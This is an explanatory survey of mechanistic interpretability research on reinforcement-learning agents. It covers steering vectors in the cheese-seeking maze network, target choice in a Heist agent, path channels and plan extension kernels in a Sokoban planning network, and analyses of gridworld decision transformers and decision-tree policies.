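Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they did not find. That is likely, but the edit may also be a poor imitation of cheese. Real cheese produces a pattern of activations in each channel, whereas the edit changes one number per channel, with a hand-tuned strength.

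### A belief or a motivation?

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter on their write-up objected that the channel could simply encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief is the obvious thing to change when someone moves the cheese. The commenter also argued that editing beliefs would not reliably control a more capable agent. An agent that makes complicated plans may respond to a false belief in ways that are hard to predict, so controlling it would require changing its values.

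Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, replied that changing where the mouse "thinks" it will find the cheese counts as changing its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" Turner meant the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a place that changes with the cheese's position. Turner argued that any motivation must ultimately be made of parts that are not motivations, and that one of those parts may just record a location. Turner agreed that editing beliefs was not a practical way to control advanced AI and was more interested in how training produces such circuits.

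Most of the evidence fits the commenter's description of the channel. When the team resampled the eleven channels from a maze with cheese near the corner, the mouse went to that location. When the cheese in the other maze was far from the corner, the mouse ignored it, as it often ignores real cheese there. The edit changed where the cheese seemed to be, while the rest of the network still determined whether the mouse pursued it. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more eager, which also fits this description, because strengthening a motivation should have that effect.

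Some evidence, however, suggests that the channels are not interchangeable copies of one location. The team found that editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. In another reply, the team suggested that each channel starts a slightly different computation that encourages the pursuit of cheese under different conditions. Still, the differences could arise in later layers, and Mini and colleagues said that they did not yet deeply understand how those layers use the channels.

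Under Turner's definition, the dispute is partly about words, since channel 55 can record a location and also belong to a larger circuit that attracts the mouse. The substantive question is whether anyone can change how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse without changing where the mouse detects the cheese. Another commenter suggested subtracting the cheese vector at different layers. Subtracting it at the input erases the cheese from the image, and this should keep working in layers that are still decoding the image. The layer where it stops working might be where the network starts to choose its moves.

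*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* reports a more direct attempt to change the goals of an agent that gathers and crafts items. The experimenters trained linear probes to predict from the agent's activations which item it would go for next, then tried using the probes' directions as steering vectors to give it different goals. They partly redirected some of the agent's reflexes but failed to redirect any goal-directed reasoning.

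### A channel that means "up"

In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Betley looked for the source of the mouse's mistakes closer to the network's output. Betley compared pairs of mazes in which the mouse had to go up in one and right in the other to get the cheese. Parts of the network with the same activations in both mazes could not be responsible for the different moves. The activations of channel 121 in the last convolutional layer differed a lot. They summed to as much as 36.7 when the path to the cheese led up, and as little as 1.4 otherwise.

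The channel reliably signalled the way up to the cheese in mazes like those from training, but in other mazes it often signalled the way to the corner instead. When Betley set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%.

This is one of the few results that link the misgeneralisation to a particular part of the network. During training, "up towards the cheese" and "up towards the corner" were usually the same direction, so nothing forced the channel to distinguish them. But the mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, so a mouse less inclined to go up can usually reach cheese in the bottom-right corner more easily. Removing any signal that favours going up might therefore have helped, even if it had nothing to do with the corner. Even after the edit, the mouse missed the cheese in almost half of the mazes,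 so channel 121 can be only part of the explanation.

### An agent with several targets

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* summarises a University of Cape Town master's thesis on an agent with up to four objects to find, compared with the mouse's one. In the Procgen game Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. Its network has five convolutional layers, compared with the mouse's fifteen, and the agent mastered the game after about 800 million steps of PPO training.

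The Cape Town researcher placed the agent in a T-shaped maze and changed only the object at the end of one arm. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. In the last convolutional layer, the average activations for different objects rose and fell almost together along the agent's route, with a mean correlation of 0.931.

If the level of activation indicates the target, shifting the level should change the target. To test this, the researcher used a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. The unedited agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. Steering with difference vectors, as Mini and colleagues had done, was much less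 effective.

The researcher proposes that strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit and rise towards zero as it collects each object. Over one episode, the mean activation of one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a constant would therefore make the activations look like those from later in the game, when the agent already has the blue key and needs the green one.

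This does not explain why a negative offset leads to the red key, a gap acknowledged in the thesis summary. The direction of the shift also differs between layers. In the second layer that the researcher edited, steering the agent to the red key required a small positive offset, +0.3, which worked 75% of the time. This makes it hard to predict which offset will lead to which target.

Setting activations to zero in chosen regions gave better evidence for the explanation. When the researcher zeroed them in three arms of the cross, the agent always went to the remaining arm, even though every path was still open. Moving the objects to different arms made no difference, so the edit affects places, not particular objects. Zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce the effect.

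The researcher also checked whether each object had its own signal that the network had mixed with others in the same channel. Sparse autoencoders, which are often used to separate mixed signals, rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of them active at once. The agent performed almost as well with the rewritten activations, but individual features still responded to several objects at different levels. This makes hidden object-specific signals less likely, though another way of separating the activations might find some.

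The thesis summary contrasts these shared channels with the mouse's "cheese channels". The contrast is less clear than it looks, because Mini and colleagues used only one kind of target and so could not test whether the mouse's channels would also respond to other kinds.

The uniform offset looks more like a change of motivation than the edits to channel 55 do, since the agent picks a different target while every object stays where it was. But if the researcher's explanation is right, the offset works by making the agent act as though it already had the blue key. That could also be an edit to a belief, in this case about progress through the game rather than location.

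Most of the results come from one saved copy of one small network. The general pattern also appeared in copies from other points in training, but the roles of individual channels changed. The offsets also create combinations of activations that never occur in play, so they may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one it normally uses to choose a target. The same may be true of experiments that set a single activation to a high value, most of which needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the normal range. The experiments with blocked-off regions are more convincing because zero is within that range.

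### From mazes to language models

The cheese vector helped to popularise a technique that researchers now use mainly on language models. Mini and colleagues cite earlier work that used similar steering vectors to change the style of sentences. But the cheese vector encouraged them to conjecture that adding a "niceness vector", or something as simple, could deeply change a model's behaviour without retraining. Early in the project, Turner gave a 60% chance that such edits could quickly change a language model's values. By May 2023, Turner and others had steered the language model GPT-2 XL by adding a vector to its activations, and similar work on Llama 2 followed in January 2024. After Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its chatbot edited to be preoccupied with the Golden Gate Bridge, Turner argued that the maze and GPT-2 experiments deserved more credit for the field's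 growth. Steering had become a common research tool for language models by 2025, but the stronger hope of simply subtracting a trait such as deception goes well beyond what the maze experiments support. Even among maze games, a difference vector can work well in one and poorly in another, as the Heist agent showed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), written by a large group of researchers, says that the field still has many problems to solve before it can deliver many of its expected benefits.

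## Reconstructing how an agent plans

The edits to the maze network showed that some channels track the cheese, but not how the network turns the cheese's position into a route. Researchers have made more progress on that question in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their work addresses Nanda's problem 8.14, on agents that may have learned to plan.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

A standard level is a 10 × 10 board with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull it back. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the player can no longer finish the level. Pushing one box onto the nearest target can also block the way for another, so the player has to work out the consequences of a push before making it.

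In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents that had no simulator for trying out moves and no built-in search procedure. Their network, the DRC, consists of convolutional layers with a memory that carries activations from one move to the next. The DRC(3,3) version has three such layers and runs them in order three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels laid out like the board. The network has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a third as many as the maze network.

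DRC(3,3) solved 99% of ordinary test levels, and Guez and colleagues argued from its behaviour that it had learned to plan. It lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels unlike those in training, where the number of boxes rose from four to seven. Trained agents also solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty when the researchers gave them extra time to compute by making them stand still for up to ten steps at the start. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured a gain of 4.7% from six such steps in a network they trained themselves.

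A planner should benefit from extra time, but so might a network that uses the time to refine a guess about its next move. Researchers had to examine the network's internals to tell which it was doing.

### Reading and writing plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on a DRC(3,3) agent to read two facts about each square:

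- whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it will next do so;
- whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

Each probe predicted one of four directions or "never" from only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. The probes did far better than ones given the board itself, so they were not just computing the answer from the positions of the walls and boxes. Adding the activations from the eight neighbouring squares barely helped.

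The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at the same time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and they sometimes changed when the first version was impossible. The routes also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues wrote different ones into its activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at each square of the short route, and the vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

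| Layer edited | Agent's own route: probe vectors | Random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can stop the agent from taking it. The third layer gives the clearest evidence for the box plans, because random vectors there rarely moved the box along the long route.

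Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read plans from a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when given time to think. We would expect this if the plans produce the benefit, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the edits are stronger evidence.

### Long plans and pacing

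Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on hard levels. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so this "pacing" seems wasteful.

Their explanation is that the agent paces to give its network time to finish a plan. Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when a mistake can do the most damage. The plan is usually worse than average when a circle begins, and improves faster than at other times. This is weak evidence, since a bad plan has more room to improve. But when they made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced individual circles with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed the same path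 as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Standing still should not have been such a good substitute if the circles mattered for some other reason.

### Path channels

Probes can show that a network has a plan without explaining how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a DRC(3,3) network. They found that many of the channels, which they call path channels, store planned moves directly, so they often didn't need probes. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box-down" channel means that the agent plans to push a box down from that square.

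They illustrate the idea with a box that has to go down twice and then right twice. On a small board with the box in the top-left square and the target in the bottom-right, the plan looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | box, ↓ | | |
| Row 2 | ↓ | | |
| Row 3 | → | → | target |

The down channel is active at the two squares marked ↓, and the right channel at the two marked →. (The real network has several channels for each direction.)

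The network builds the plan from both ends. Filters that respond to the box activate the down channel at row 1, column 1. Filters that respond to the target activate the right channel at row 3, column 2, because pushing a box right from there would put it on the target.

Other filters, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, then lengthen each piece one square at a time. A forward kernel copies "down" from row 1 to row 2, where the first push would leave the box. A backward kernel copies "right" from column 2 to column 1, where the box must come from. Turn kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, which joins the "down" piece to the "right" piece. Turn kernels have smaller weights than the forward and backward kernels, so the network tends to plan a turn only when it cannot continue straight.

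On its own, the forward kernel would also copy "right" onto the target square, and the plan would push the box off the target. Negative contributions from the target prevent this copying, and similar contributions stop plans from running into walls.

Negative values can also undo part of a plan. Suppose a wall is at row 3, column 2. The right channel becomes negative there, and the extension kernels carry the negative value back along the route, just as they carry a positive one. This weakens "down" at the start and lets another route replace the original, such as right twice and then down twice.

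Without the wall, both routes are equally good, and "down" and "right" are both active at the box's square. Channels for different directions suppress each other there, so a small advantage grows until only one direction remains active. In the tie that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the down channel had the advantage because it reinforces itself more strongly.

This competition would be a problem if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions. The network avoids this by storing the later push in separate long-term channels, which mostly hold moves more than ten steps away. After the first push, the network transfers the later one to a short-term channel.

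Finally, the network turns the plan for the box into a plan for the agent, which has to stand above a box to push it down. A few more channels pick out the agent's next move and pass it to the output. After the agent makes the push, the new picture of the board erases that move from the plan.

### How well the explanation holds up

Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. To test this classification, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute their activations from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they erased all the path channels and by 10.5% when they erased the 37 others. Part of the difference comes from group size, so they also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. Long plans therefore depend mainly on the path channels, although the others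 matter too.

They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action. Edits to the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probes. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the channels give better control over boxes. The improvement was much clearer for channels that represent the agent's own movement, where the success rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probes.

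Other experiments tested individual steps of the explanation. When the researchers removed the connections between the down and right channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. When they changed negative values at obstacles to positive ones, the plan next to the obstacle survived in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in short-term channels often come from competition between directions, which this test did not separate from pruning.

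The explanation also helped them fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where plans faded before they reached the target. With a replacement output layer that could handle larger boards, the network solved zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 × 25.

Four more networks, trained with different seeds, also had path channels and extension kernels, and most of them clearly showed the competition between directions. This is reassuring because the seed changed what agents preferred in the maze experiments. But the evidence from the extra networks comes from automatic labels and patterns in the weights, and the detailed experiments were all on the first network.

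Taufeeque and colleagues left much unexplained. They could not interpret 21 channels, and they do not know what determines when the network leaves one box to work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Their account also mostly leaves out the cell state, which is part of the network's memory, although replacing it with its average value at the start of each step lowers performance by about 21%.

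### Search or learned heuristics?

Nanda asked whether agents model their environment or rely on a bundle of heuristics. The Sokoban network does some of both. Its extension kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a model of the game. But they are also simple local rules, and the network does not seem to need to simulate the whole board.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They found no representation of a plan's value, and the levels that took the network longer were not the ones that took more work for A*, a standard search algorithm.

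The path channels weaken that conclusion, since they hold competing routes at the same time and let the network abandon one that hits a wall. But they do not seem to contain a proper comparison of outcomes. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one, although it would take more steps. It normally chooses short routes because they connect first, not because it adds up the steps in each.

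"Search" therefore describes reasonably well how the network finds a route, but it is a misleading name for how the network chooses between routes. By Bush and colleagues' looser standard, the agent does plan, because it forms plans, checks them against their consequences and acts on them.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. They have better evidence for the reasoning than for the goal. In all these levels, the agent does what was intended, which is to get boxes onto targets. Finding out what else it might be pursuing would require levels that separate the targets from some proxy for them, as the mazes do with the cheese and the corner.

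They also compare the path channels to the estimates that a Q-learning agent makes. This is only an analogy, because their agent was trained with an actor-critic method, so the work does not address Nanda's problem 8.18. It is relevant to problem 8.15, which is to explain a small policy-gradient agent in a gridworld, although this network is larger than Nanda seems to have meant. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* tries a similar approach with two cooperating agents on a simpler 9 × 7 board. A linear probe could read one agent's hidden intention from the other's activations, but the method failed in the more complicated game Overcooked.

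### Transformers in gridworlds

For problem 8.8, on decision transformers, Bloom and Colognese chose a much easier task. The agent has to reach a green square without hitting a wall or one of several moving obstacles. It scores up to 1 for reaching the square and -1 for a collision. They first trained an agent with PPO, then trained a one-layer transformer on records of its games. The transformer's only inputs are the current view and the reward the user asks for. It should head for the green square if the user asks for 0.9, and avoid both the square and collisions if the user asks for 0.

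The network is simple enough that its preference for going forward over turning right is a sum of contributions from its parts. Calculating each contribution is called attribution. One of them comes directly from the square in front of the agent and is roughly

0.27 × object number − 0.742 × colour number.

The numbers are arbitrary codes that MiniGrid assigns to objects and colours.

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Contribution to "forward" |
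|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This part of the network steers the agent toward the goal and strongly away from walls, but hardly reacts to obstacles. This is partly because an obstacle's input value is three quarters of the goal's. Early versions of the agent that learned to avoid obstacles also avoided the goal. Bloom regretted not giving each type of object its own on–off input.

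The network has two attention heads, which move information between parts of the input, and one of them makes up for the weakness. When the square ahead is empty, this head draws on the requested reward, which favours going forward. When the square is blocked, it draws on the view, which favours turning. With this head ablated, the agent walked into obstacles even when the user asked for a high reward.

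The other head keeps the agent out of the goal when the user asks for a low reward, but only if the agent approaches from above. If it approaches from the left, a different part of the network keeps it out. A single rule for avoiding the goal would have covered both cases, so this agent looks much more like a bundle of heuristics than the Sokoban player does. Bloom described the analysis as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence.

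Bloom continued with MemoryDT, a three-layer model, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. The model imitates an agent that sees an instruction and must go to whichever of two places matches it. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* reports that the model's representation of its input has extensive structure reflecting the gridworld. Spies, Edwards and colleagues studied other kinds of transformers in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, using sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis to examine how they represent mazes. *From memories to maps* (2025) examines a transformer that learns to navigate new environments from its memory of recent experience, without changing its weights.

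### Policies that are readable from the start

Sascha Marton's thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, includes a decision tree that first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). The tree controls an agent that sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it and has to avoid lava on its way to the top-right corner.

The tree's rules amounted to avoiding lava and keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which made it follow the wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with ordinary neural networks. The researchers then retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random places, and the new rules included stepping into the goal when it was in view.

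The paper calls the original failure goal misgeneralisation. By the definition of Shah and colleagues, it looks more like a loss of skill, because an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing any goal. Still, the researchers could predict the failure by reading the policy, which nobody can yet do with the maze network. However, small trees can't handle every task. On Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the tree scored −57 on average, compared with 241 for a neural network.

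The researchers also tried training a neural network first and then fitting a tree to its behaviour, but the resulting trees often performed much worse than the networks. The same could happen in problem 8.19, where the copy is a second neural network, and a copy that plays differently may have little in common internally with the original. Bloom and Colognese partially attempted this problem by training a transformer on another agent's games, but they did not look for the transformer's circuits in that agent.
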